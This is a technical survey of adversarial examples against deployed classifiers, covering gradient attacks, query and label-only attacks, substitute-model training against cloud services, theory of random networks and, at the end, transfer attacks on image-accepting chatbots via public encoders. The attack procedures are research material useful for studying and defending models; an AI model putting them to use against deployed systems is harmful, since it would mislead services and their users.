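# Adversarial examples against deployed models: how attackers find the decision boundary at test time, and what reduces the exposure

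## What a deployed classifier reveals and what an attacker can do with it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The input is usually an image, and a change to its pixels that a person can hardly see may turn a correct label into an absurd one. The attack takes place at test time (or inference time), after training, when the model answers new inputs and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. The attacker doesn't need to alter the training data or even have a copy of it. The difficulty of the attack depends largely on how much the attacker can find out about the model.

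Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, date the earliest work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get an email past a simple spam filter and leave it readable. The attack on neural networks dates from 2013, when two groups developed it with different aims. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013 and went online four years later, set out to evade detectors of malicious PDF files. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what image networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer and expected it to show up in the object or the background, but the changes they found were almost invisible.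 The group coined the term "adversarial examples". In one of their demonstrations, the network classified every photograph in an altered set as "ostrich".

### The decision boundary and the distance to it

A trained classifier is a fixed function. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, write it as a map from a list of n numbers to one of k labels. For a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit, n is 784. The model computes a score for each class and reports the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single score g(x) is enough. For example, a malware detector reports "malicious" when g(x) is zero or more and "legitimate" when it is below zero.

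The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's answer switches. With two classes, these are the inputs where g(x) = 0, and with more classes, they are the inputs where the two highest scores tie. An input's distance from the boundary is the length of the smallest change that carries it across. Szegedy and colleagues set out to find the shortest change r to an image x such that x + r receives a chosen wrong label l and every pixel stays within its permitted range. The exact minimum is hard to find for a neural network, so they used an approximation, which still produced a close, misclassified neighbour for every image they tried.

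Two measures of a change's length are common. The ℓ∞ length is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 length, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The two can differ widely. If each of 10,000 pixels shifts by 0.02, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the ℓ∞ length is 0.02 and the ℓ2 length is 0.02 × √10,000 = 2. If a single black pixel turns white, both lengths are 1. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest length the attacker may use. The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack achieves its goal.

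The budget is a stand-in for human perception. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a broader definition of adversarial examples, which includes any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however large the change. Their example is someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and wants to escape automatic copyright matching. Viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a large border, so the pirate has no reason to keep the change invisible. This is a fair criticism of the budget as a model of real attackers, but the budget still allows researchers to compare attacks and defences on equal terms.

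An attacker also has little reason to stop right at the boundary. Biggio and colleagues point out that the operator could then undo the attack by moving the threshold slightly, so they had their attacker push the score as far to the wrong side as the budget allowed.

The attacks above do not change the training data. In a poisoning attack, an attacker with a way to influence training inserts or alters examples so that the trained model is faulty. Biggio and Roli describe one in which spam full of ordinary words taught a spam filter to block legitimate mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, divides attacks into those at the training stage and those at the deployment stage. Backdoor attacks involve both, because the attacker plants a pattern during training and presents the same pattern later to trigger the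 error. A test-time attack requires only a way to submit an input, since whatever the data contributed is already in the weights. Some networks with random, untrained weights provably have adversarial examples too.

### Ten thousand small changes

Why should a tiny change be enough? The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

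Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the score is 2. The attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so all 10,000 together lower it by 2. The score is now 0, which puts the image on the decision boundary, and any further change in the same direction flips the label. In an ordinary image file, with 255 steps between black and white, a change of 0.02 is about five steps.

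The size of the effect depends on the direction of each pixel's change. If the attacker chose at random whether to raise or lower each pixel, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth as far. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast in experiments on handwritten digits. About half the digits were still classified correctly under random noise so heavy that they were hardly readable, while adversarial changes around a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

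*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule behind this arithmetic. An attacker who can change each of n pixels by up to ε can shift the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. With the same budget per pixel, the shift therefore grows with the number of pixels. If the classifier above had only 100 pixels and weights of the same size, the attacker would have to change each pixel by 2, twice the full range from black to white.

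For a linear classifier the gradient, the list of slopes that gives the change in the score for a small change in each pixel, is just the list of weights, and it is the same everywhere. For a neural network it differs from one input to the next. But backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to work out how to adjust the weights, computes the slopes for the pixels just as readily. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method:

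x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, which training minimizes and which is large when the model's answer is far from the true label y. The weights θ stay fixed. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel brightens, and the sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. So each pixel moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss. For the linear classifier, the formula gives exactly the move in the example.

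One such step greatly increased the error rates of models of the time. With ε = 0.25, a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s went from 1.6% errors to 99%. A neural network that read all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of this size is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits easily. Goodfellow and colleagues also showed a case in which ε = 0.007 was enough to make a much larger network misclassify a colour photograph.

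They took these results as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that count against this explanation. Many networks divide their input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region, but they were found in different ones, and the network bent more along the gradient-sign direction than along a random direction. The success of the gradient-sign method therefore doesn't establish why it works. Because the network bends, an attacker can usually do better than take one large step. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues had already used many small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and pulling the input back whenever it left the allowed budget.

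### Four levels of access

Everything so far has assumed that the attacker can compute the gradient. Whether that is so depends on what the operator gives away.

With the full weights, an attacker can compute the gradient exactly on a private machine and try any number of candidate inputs before sending one to the deployed model. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks white-box, and note that researchers study them mainly as a worst case for testing defences.

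An attacker who can see the model's scores but not its weights can estimate the gradient by probing. If brightening one pixel of the linear example by 0.1 moves the score by 0.001, the weight of that pixel is 0.01. Doing this for every pixel takes 10,001 queries, where a query is one input sent to the model and the answer received. For a neural network, the attacker would have to repeat these queries after each step. Later attacks need far fewer queries because they change many pixels at once along random directions. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, reports that methods with access to all the scores often need fewer than 100 queries when any wrong label will do. Targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong label, are harder.

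With label-only access, the attacker sees the chosen class but no scores. Small probes around the original image are useless because they all return the same label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) argued that this is the realistic case for many deployed systems. It showed that an attacker can start from any input that already gets the wrong label, however different it looks, and move it step by step towards the original while the label stays wrong. HopSkipJump, a later attack, wastes far fewer steps because it estimates the slope of the boundary from yes-or-no answers.

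An attacker who can't query the target has to craft adversarial examples on a substitute model that they can inspect, and hope the examples transfer, meaning that they also succeed against the target. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware writer who can't test files against the victim's scanner beforehand. Biggio and colleagues found early on that a crude substitute can be enough. They trained theirs on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and attacks built on it evaded the target almost as often as attacks made with full knowledge of the target. They used the target's own labels for those files, but the true labels, which require no queries, gave similar results.

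Many commercial services return scores for only the few most likely classes, which falls between returning all scores and returning none. Suya and colleagues found just one published attack designed for this case. They built a better one and compared it with an existing label-only attack, in a setting where the service revealed the score of the top class. The label-only attack mostly did better, although it ignored the score. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so in principle it never hurts, but it helps only if someone has worked out how to use it. A label-only service is therefore not necessarily much safer than one that also shows a score.

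### Repeatable, gradual and open

"Deterministic continuous inference" can refer to three separate properties of a deployed model, and a service may have any of them without the others.

- **Repeatable answers** (deterministic inference): the same input always produces the same output. This gives the attacker clean comparisons, since any difference between two answers must come from the change in the input.
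- **Gradual scores** (a continuous score): a small change in the input changes the score only a little. This gives the attacker a slope to follow, and so a sign of progress long before the label changes.
- **An open service**: the model accepts queries at any time and in any number. This gives the attacker as many attempts as the attack needs.

If a model can give different answers to the same input, the attacker has to separate the effect of each probe from the noise. Brendel and colleagues thought that random elements inside a model would severely hamper attacks that estimate gradients from scores. How freely an attacker can query a model depends mostly on the operator's policy. Suya and colleagues list several practical constraints: operators can limit the rate of queries, charge for them, or watch for suspicious ones. At the other extreme, they describe a model that runs in encrypted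 form on the attacker's own hardware, where the weights stay hidden but nobody counts the queries.

A continuous score can still change sharply. Szegedy and colleagues called the behaviour of neural networks "fairly discontinuous", but their own analysis shows that the scores are continuous and may be very steep. For each layer, they computed an upper bound on how much it can magnify a change in its input. In the photograph classifier they examined, the bounds for the eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small enough one would rule them out. A continuous score can also be too flat to guide an attacker's search. When Biggio and colleagues attacked neural networks that detected malicious PDFs, the score hardly changed far from the boundary, and for most files the search stopped after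 a few steps. The search recovered once they added a second aim, which was to move each file towards the features of known legitimate files.

In the linear example, the label changes only when the score crosses zero. The nearly equal scores 0.001 and −0.001 produce opposite labels, while 2 and 0.001 produce the same label. Hiding the scores therefore removes the slope information away from the boundary, but an attacker can still locate the boundary by finding where the label changes.

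### Defending before or after the attack

Biggio and Roli distinguish two ways of responding to such attacks, a distinction that Gilmer and colleagues trace to an earlier paper the two wrote with Giorgio Fumera. In a reactive defence, the operator studies an attack that has succeeded and then develops a countermeasure. Spam filtering worked this way for years. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Operators responded by fingerprinting known spam images and using software to extract text from pictures. Spammers then covered the images with random specks, and operators trained new classifiers on the images' visual features.

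A proactive defence is in place before anyone has seen the attack. The designer lists plausible threats, simulates them, adds protection where the simulation shows a need, and repeats the cycle before the system goes live. Biggio and Roli describe two kinds of proactive defence. One changes the model, for example by training it on simulated attacks, so that it holds up even against someone who knows everything about it. The other withholds information from the attacker, for example by randomising the output or detecting probes. They add that repair after an attack can be cheaper and more effective in some applications, but it cannot stop an attack that nobody has seen before.

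Gilmer and colleagues distinguish defences by who moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the operator can collect samples of its output and train against them. With a proactive defence, the operator moves first, so the defence has to withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of it. A test against older attacks provides little evidence that it can. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov published a PDF malware detector in 2013 and reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files. They attributed this to the detector's complicated, non-linear scoring. Biggio and Roli argue that the strategy was suited to linear classifiers and was never a serious test of this one. Šrndić and Laskov later used the 2013 gradient attack on non-linear PDF detectors and found that it could evade them.

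## Networks with random weights: adversarial examples without any training data

A neural network starts with random weights, which training then adjusts to fit the data. An untrained network holds no information about any dataset, so it provides a clean test of whether adversarial examples arise only from something in the training data. If they do, an untrained network should have none.

Accuracy is not meaningful for an untrained network, so the definition of an adversarial example can't depend on correct labels. Theorists instead consider a network with a single output and treat the sign of that output as the label. An adversarial example is then an input that produces the opposite sign and whose distance from the original input is very small relative to the original's length.

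### A random linear classifier

A linear classifier already shows the effect. Suppose it has d inputs and the score

g(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each weight is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Let the input x have Euclidean length √d, so that its entries are typically about 1 in size.

The score is a sum of d independent terms. The term wᵢxᵢ has variance xᵢ²/d, so the sum has variance (x₁² + x₂² + …)/d = d/d = 1, and the score is typically about 1 in size. The gradient is the list of weights. Its squared length is a sum of d squares that average 1/d each, so its length is also about 1. A step of length s against the gradient therefore lowers a positive score by about s. A step of length about 1 brings the score to zero, and a slightly longer one flips its sign.

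The distance to the boundary is generally about ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input. When d is 10,000, the input has length 100 and the step to the boundary is 1% of that, so a typical entry changes by about 0.01. When d is a million, the step is only 0.1% of the input's length.

A random linear classifier's score depends only on the part of the input x that lies along the weight vector w. When the dimension d is large, w is almost perpendicular to any given x, so that part is about 1/√d of x's length, and the attacker has to reverse only that part. Even a cleverer attack can do little better than following the gradient. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) point out in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that flipping a random linear classifier almost always takes a change of the order of ‖x‖/√d.

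### From one layer to many

In a neural network the slope at the starting point may be a poor guide by the end of the step. A proof has to show that the gradient hardly changes over so short a distance. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, give the clearest version. Their network has one hidden layer of k neurons:

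f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ · x)

Each neuron takes a random weighted sum of the input, with weights of variance 1/d as before, and passes it through a fixed function ψ, the activation. The network then adds up the results with random signs aⱼ, each +1 or −1. For an input of length √d, the following holds with high probability:

- The score is at most about 1 in size.
- The gradient has a roughly constant length, whatever the value of d.
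- A step of length s changes the gradient by at most about s/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

When d is 10,000, a step of length 1 changes the gradient by about 1%. The slope at the start therefore stays accurate throughout the step, and a single step of constant length flips the sign of the output, as in the linear case. The network may be far from linear over distances comparable to the input's length, but the attack's step is much shorter.

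This argument requires a smooth activation. The widely used ReLU, which returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, is not smooth at zero. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues instead show that a short step switches only a few neurons on or off.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, had proved the first result of this kind for Euclidean distance. They assumed a fixed number of layers, each far narrower than the one before, which keeps the gradient from vanishing. Under that assumption, an attacker who follows the gradient continuously will flip the sign of the output after a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, again ignoring logarithmic factors, with probability approaching 1 as d grows. The result holds for any input distribution. Earlier proofs had assumed particular data distributions on which every possible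 classifier is vulnerable. Daniely and Schacham argue that such cases are less interesting because people classify images without being fooled, so a robust classifier must exist.

Bubeck and colleagues removed the narrowing condition for two-layer networks and replaced the continuous path with a single step. Their result holds for almost any hidden-layer width below exponential in d, although the ReLU proof does not cover widths close to the number of inputs. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. The widths can increase or decrease from layer to layer, provided the narrowest exceeds a certain power of the logarithm of the widest.

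Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues show that a very wide random network with at least d³ layers, where d is the input dimension, will probably give nearly the same output for every input of a given length, so the output's sign never changes and the network has no adversarial examples. For d = 10,000, that is a trillion layers. Such a network would also be useless as a classifier. The behavior at intermediate depths is unknown.

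*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) later removed the restriction on width. The largest remaining gap was convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) covered these with a different argument. A random first layer is equally likely to appear in any rotation, so testing one input on a random network is equivalent to testing a randomly rotated input on a fixed network. With a suitably symmetric activation, half of the rotated inputs score positive and half negative. In high dimensions, almost every point in such a space is very close to any region that fills half of it, so almost every input has a near neighbour with the opposite sign. The later layers can have any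 weights that don't depend on the first layer.

Daniely's proof shows that a nearby adversarial example exists, but not how to find it. For networks of fixed depth with smooth activations, Daniely and Mehalel find one with a single gradient step of about the shortest possible length. Both results are informative only when each position of the input holds many numbers. A pixel in a colour photograph holds three, so the results don't yet cover ordinary image classifiers, even untrained ones.

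Bubeck and colleagues also checked their prediction on 100 random networks with 100 inputs each. Once d and k both exceeded 50, a step along the gradient flipped the network's output for every input. This success rate is weak evidence by itself, because at d = 50 the search allowed steps longer than the input. The stronger evidence is that the smallest successful step stayed roughly constant on average as d grew, even though the inputs became longer. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly.

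### Do trained networks behave the same way?

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linear behaviour. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reports bending in trained networks, which suggests that training only partly preserves this behaviour.

Adversarial examples lie at similar distances in trained networks and random ones. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They scaled each image to length 28, the square root of its 784 pixels, so the theory for random networks predicts adversarial examples at a distance of about 1. For most of the 1,000 images they tried, they found an adversarial example within a few units. Training had moved the boundary somewhat farther away, but it was still close.

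Trained networks, like linear classifiers, are much more easily fooled by changes in a chosen direction than in a random one. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to separate pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each of these images, up to five times as large as the change made by the successful attack. At least one random change altered the label for only 2.6% of the images. Their explanation is that when an input lies near a flat stretch of boundary, the chance that a random change crosses it falls exponentially with the number of dimensions.

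### Fragile features in the data

In a rival account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to the data. They argue that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn these patterns along with the ones people use.

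A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average over the data. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker has changed every input, within the perturbation budget, to make y · f(x) as small as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. For example, the shape of a dog's ears may be robust, but a faint texture that happens to be more common in photographs of dogs would be non-robust, since an attacker can add or erase it without anyone noticing.

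To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary trained network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabeled, because a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They did this for CIFAR-10 and for a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

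| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Only the small alterations connected the images with their new labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class. If they had exploited only one network's quirks, a new network would have learned nothing from them about clean images.

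The bottom row has the lowest accuracy but provides the strongest evidence. When the new class is random, a little information about the visible object can leak into the new labels, and Gabriel Goh measured a small effect of this kind. In the bottom row, the old class determines the new one, so every dog might be relabeled as a cat and every cat as another class. A network that learned the visible shapes from that set would get nearly every clean test image wrong, so the network that scored 43.7% must have relied on something other than those shapes.

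A companion experiment has replicated less well. Ilyas and colleagues used a network trained to resist attacks to build a dataset meant to contain only robust features, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, their network classified only 2.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on attacked images. They conclude that the dataset still contains non-robust features.

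### Existence and transfer

Random networks rule out the strongest version of the features account, which is that fragile learned features are the only cause of adversarial examples. An untrained network has learned no features, but it still has adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that fragile features are the only cause. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that fool one network but not others. When he relabelled these and trained a new network on them, it did not learn to classify clean images.

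Crawford and colleagues call such cases "adversarial bugs" and looked for them in ordinary attacks. They compared the attacked network with four others that had the same design and training but different random starting weights. They counted an altered image as a bug of the attacked network if it hardly affected the other four. Bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the budget was small, while fragile features accounted for most of them when it was larger.

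The two kinds also differ in how well they survive changes to the image. The group applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training to the adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while 86% of the examples built not to transfer went back to the correct label. A trained network can evidently be vulnerable for both reasons at once, although Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between them.

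Separately trained networks often share adversarial examples, and random weights do not explain this transfer. If a second random linear classifier has weights independent of the first, a step of length 1 that flips the first classifier's output has an arbitrary direction relative to the second's weights. With d = 10,000, the step changes the second classifier's score by about 0.01. That score is typically about 1 in magnitude, so its sign stays the same more than 99% of the time.

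The features account predicts this, because networks that learn from similar data should pick up similar fragile patterns. To test the prediction, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, which they had made with the network ResNet-50, and measured each design's accuracy on clean images. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after normal training.

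A newer explanation is based on how networks store information. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied small networks with fewer internal dimensions than classes. The directions that represent different classes then overlap, so evidence for one class also changes the scores of others, and an attacker can combine many of these small changes. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

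Stevinson and colleagues then trained such networks from different random starts and tested each one's adversarial examples on the others. When the inputs varied independently, every training run arranged the classes differently and 5% of the attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. Correlations across all the classes forced nearly the same arrangement each time, and 98% transferred. Attacks therefore transferred reliably only when the data had enough structure to push separate networks towards the same solution. The group presents overlap as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability, and its cleanest results come from toy models.

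Fragile features probably don't fully explain transfer either. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that networks trained to resist attacks are better sources of transferable examples than ordinary networks, even though they should rely less on fragile features. These networks focused more on the object and less on texture or background, which suggests that attacks on visible features that many networks share can also transfer.

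### Boundaries that hug the data

Two further explanations assume that natural images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and only a few directions of change turn one plausible photograph into another.

In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin propose that the decision boundary can tilt until it lies close to the sheet containing the data. The tilt reduces accuracy only slightly, because the data hardly vary in that direction, but it lets a short step off the sheet cross the boundary. As evidence, they varied the strength of regularization, a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting the training data too closely. With a very weak penalty, the boundary tilted and strong adversarial examples appeared, while a very strong penalty nearly eliminated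 them. They also describe classes of images on which linear classifiers have no adversarial examples, which is evidence against any claim that linearity alone causes them. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), Kim, Seo and Jeon conjecture that training on attacked images removes the tilt. In their experiments, stronger attacks during training brought the resulting adversarial examples closer to the sheet.

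*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir and Melamed, 2021) describes how such a boundary might form. Early in training, a randomly oriented boundary quickly moves close to the sheet of images. Training then slowly pushes shallow dimples into the boundary until each training image is on the correct side. Every image is therefore close to the boundary, and the shortest way across leads off the sheet, which would explain why adversarial changes look like noise rather than like the other class. As support, the paper reports experiments on synthetic and natural images in which changes that stayed on the sheet had very different properties from changes that left it.

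Both explanations concern how training shapes the boundary, so neither can account for adversarial examples in untrained networks. They are compatible with the random-network theorems if training starts with a boundary that is already close to most inputs and moves it only as far as accuracy requires. The distance of a few units that Daniely and Schacham measured is consistent with this account, but no one has proved it for realistic networks.

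### What training data still gives an attacker

Training data becomes useful when an attacker can neither inspect nor query the target and has to work on a substitute model. A substitute with random weights would be nearly useless because it would lack the patterns that a trained substitute shares with the target.

The attacker doesn't need the operator's own dataset for this. According to Ilyas and colleagues, classifiers trained on separate samples of the same kind of data tend to rely on similar fragile features, so a new collection of similar images could work. The results of Stevinson and colleagues suggest that more of the attacks should transfer when the attacker's data more closely reproduce the correlations in the target's data.

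## Attacks built on substitute models, from 2016 cloud services to 2026 chatbots

The 2013 attack on PDF detectors could work through a substitute model, but the attackers needed a collection of real files to train it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues started with only 100 or 150 images. They attacked image classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google without access to the models' weights or design, using only the labels that the services returned. They generated the rest of the substitute's training images themselves and used the target model to label them.

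### Training a substitute on the target's answers

With unlimited queries, an attacker could copy any classifier by asking for the label of every possible input. A 28-by-28 image with 256 grey levels per pixel has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, so the attacker has to choose. Papernot and colleagues first tried random noise, but substitutes trained on it did not learn, probably because noise has so little in common with real images. They then used the substitute's own gradient to choose the queries:

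1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
4. From each image x, make a new one by moving every pixel a small step λ in the direction that raises the substitute's score for the label y that the target gave to x.
5. Add the new images to the collection and go back to step 2.

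Step 4 in symbols is

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_y(x))

where F_y is the substitute's score for class y. This looks like the fast gradient sign method, but here it serves to find informative queries. The substitute's output changes quickly in these directions, so the target's labels there are especially useful for moving the substitute's boundary to the right place.

The collection doubles in every round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. To slow this growth, the group later made new images from only 400 randomly chosen ones in each round after the third. Ten rounds then took 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

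The substitute only has to approximate the target's decision boundary, which takes far fewer queries than copying the target exactly. Papernot and colleagues cite an earlier attack that needed 108,200 queries to recover all 2,225 weights of a small neural network. Their own substitutes had more than 100,000 weights and needed about 2,000 queries.

The target's output doesn't need to change gradually either. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, so its output changes in jumps and has no slope to follow. The attacker can still train a smooth substitute on the tree's labels and follow the substitute's slope. After nine rounds, though, neural-network substitutes agreed with the tree on only 61% of test images, compared with 84% to 89% for four other kinds of classifier. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), found that adversarial examples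 also transfer between models trained with different techniques.

### MetaMind, Amazon and Google

All three services automatically trained models on data that customers uploaded. Papernot and colleagues uploaded standard images of handwritten digits, so they knew the training data, but they did not use it in the attack. MetaMind's service took 36 hours to produce a classifier with 94.97% accuracy.

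The group built a substitute with 81.20% accuracy from 150 digit images outside the training set, and MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with it. They also built a substitute from 100 digits they drew by hand on a laptop trackpad, to rule out any help from similarities between the 150 images and the training set. This second substitute, trained with 6,400 queries, had only 67.00% accuracy, but the target misclassified 78.72% of its adversarial examples. Evidently, a substitute did not need high accuracy to produce examples that transferred. In a similar test on traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from substitutes with 71%.

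For Amazon and Google, the group compared two kinds of substitute, a neural network and a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
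| 2,000 (improved method) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

According to Amazon's documentation, its model was itself a logistic regression, which helps explain why the simpler substitute did so well there with 800 queries. The attack also worked on Google's model, even though the group could not find out what kind it was.

These rates need some discounting because both targets already misread about 8% of unaltered digits, the perturbation budget of 0.3 allowed visible changes, and the targets were small classifiers for an easy task. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in this experiment was meant for models trained on the customer's own data. Cloud Vision, Google's ready-made image recogniser, was a separate product trained on large amounts of Google's data. The 2016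 results therefore show that a hosted model can be attacked through its labels, but not that 800 queries would be enough for a large one. Security researchers later copied a commercial email filter in a similar way.

### Transfer without any labels from the target

Training a substitute gets harder as the target grows. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that only a handful of companies could afford to train one for GPT-3. For large models, attackers instead used substitutes that others had already trained and published. These substitutes were not trained on the target's answers, so the attack depends entirely on how well adversarial examples transfer between separately trained models.

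Transfer rates vary widely between ordinary image classifiers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made adversarial examples from 1,000 photographs using the network ResNet-50, then tried them on other networks. They could change each pixel by at most 16/255 of its range, about 0.06. Examples made with many small gradient steps fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, but fooled VGG-16, another conventional network, only 36.5% of the time. They fooled a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the picture into square patches and processes them together, 7.5% of the time.

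A single large step fooled ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time, but it transferred better than many small steps, fooling VGG-16 54.6% of the time and the transformer 11.9%. The small steps had evidently overfitted the image to peculiarities of ResNet-50 that the other networks did not share. Later methods try to prevent this. One of them, VMI-FGSM, combines momentum with gradients averaged over slightly different versions of the image. It fooled ResNet-50 as reliably as the small steps did, and raised the success rate to 70.8% on VGG-16 and 31.9% on the transformer.

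Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found the same problem in attacks on models that match pictures with text. The usual procedure altered the text, then the image, then the text again. They simplified the first two stages and dropped the third, which caused overfitting. The resulting attack transferred better and took about 36% as long to run.

These experiments counted any wrong answer as a success. Targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong answer, transfer less easily. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a 2017 experiment on large image models in which targeted examples rarely produced the intended label on another model. The distinction disappears for a detector with two classes, such as malicious and legitimate, because there is only one wrong answer. The attacks on chatbots in 2025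 and 2026 are targeted and have much higher success rates, largely because they aim at a different part of the model.

### Matching a target image in several feature spaces

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts that a chatbot that accepts images typically has. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called features, a projector converts the features into a form that the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Because the language model receives no pixels, it will probably describe a dog if an altered photograph of a panda has the features of a dog, however capable the model is.

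Companies rarely publish the encoders in their chatbots, but many other encoders are public. CLIP and SigLIP learned to give a picture and its caption similar features, while DINOv2 learned from pictures alone. The attacker picks a target image t, whose content the chatbot should report, and looks for a small change δ to the original image x that makes

Σᵢ wᵢ · [1 − cos(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(t))]

as small as possible without changing any pixel by more than ε. Here fᵢ is the i-th public encoder and wᵢ is its weight in the sum. The cosine is 1 when two feature lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. All the encoders run on the attacker's computer, so the attacker can compute exact gradients and take hundreds of steps unobserved.

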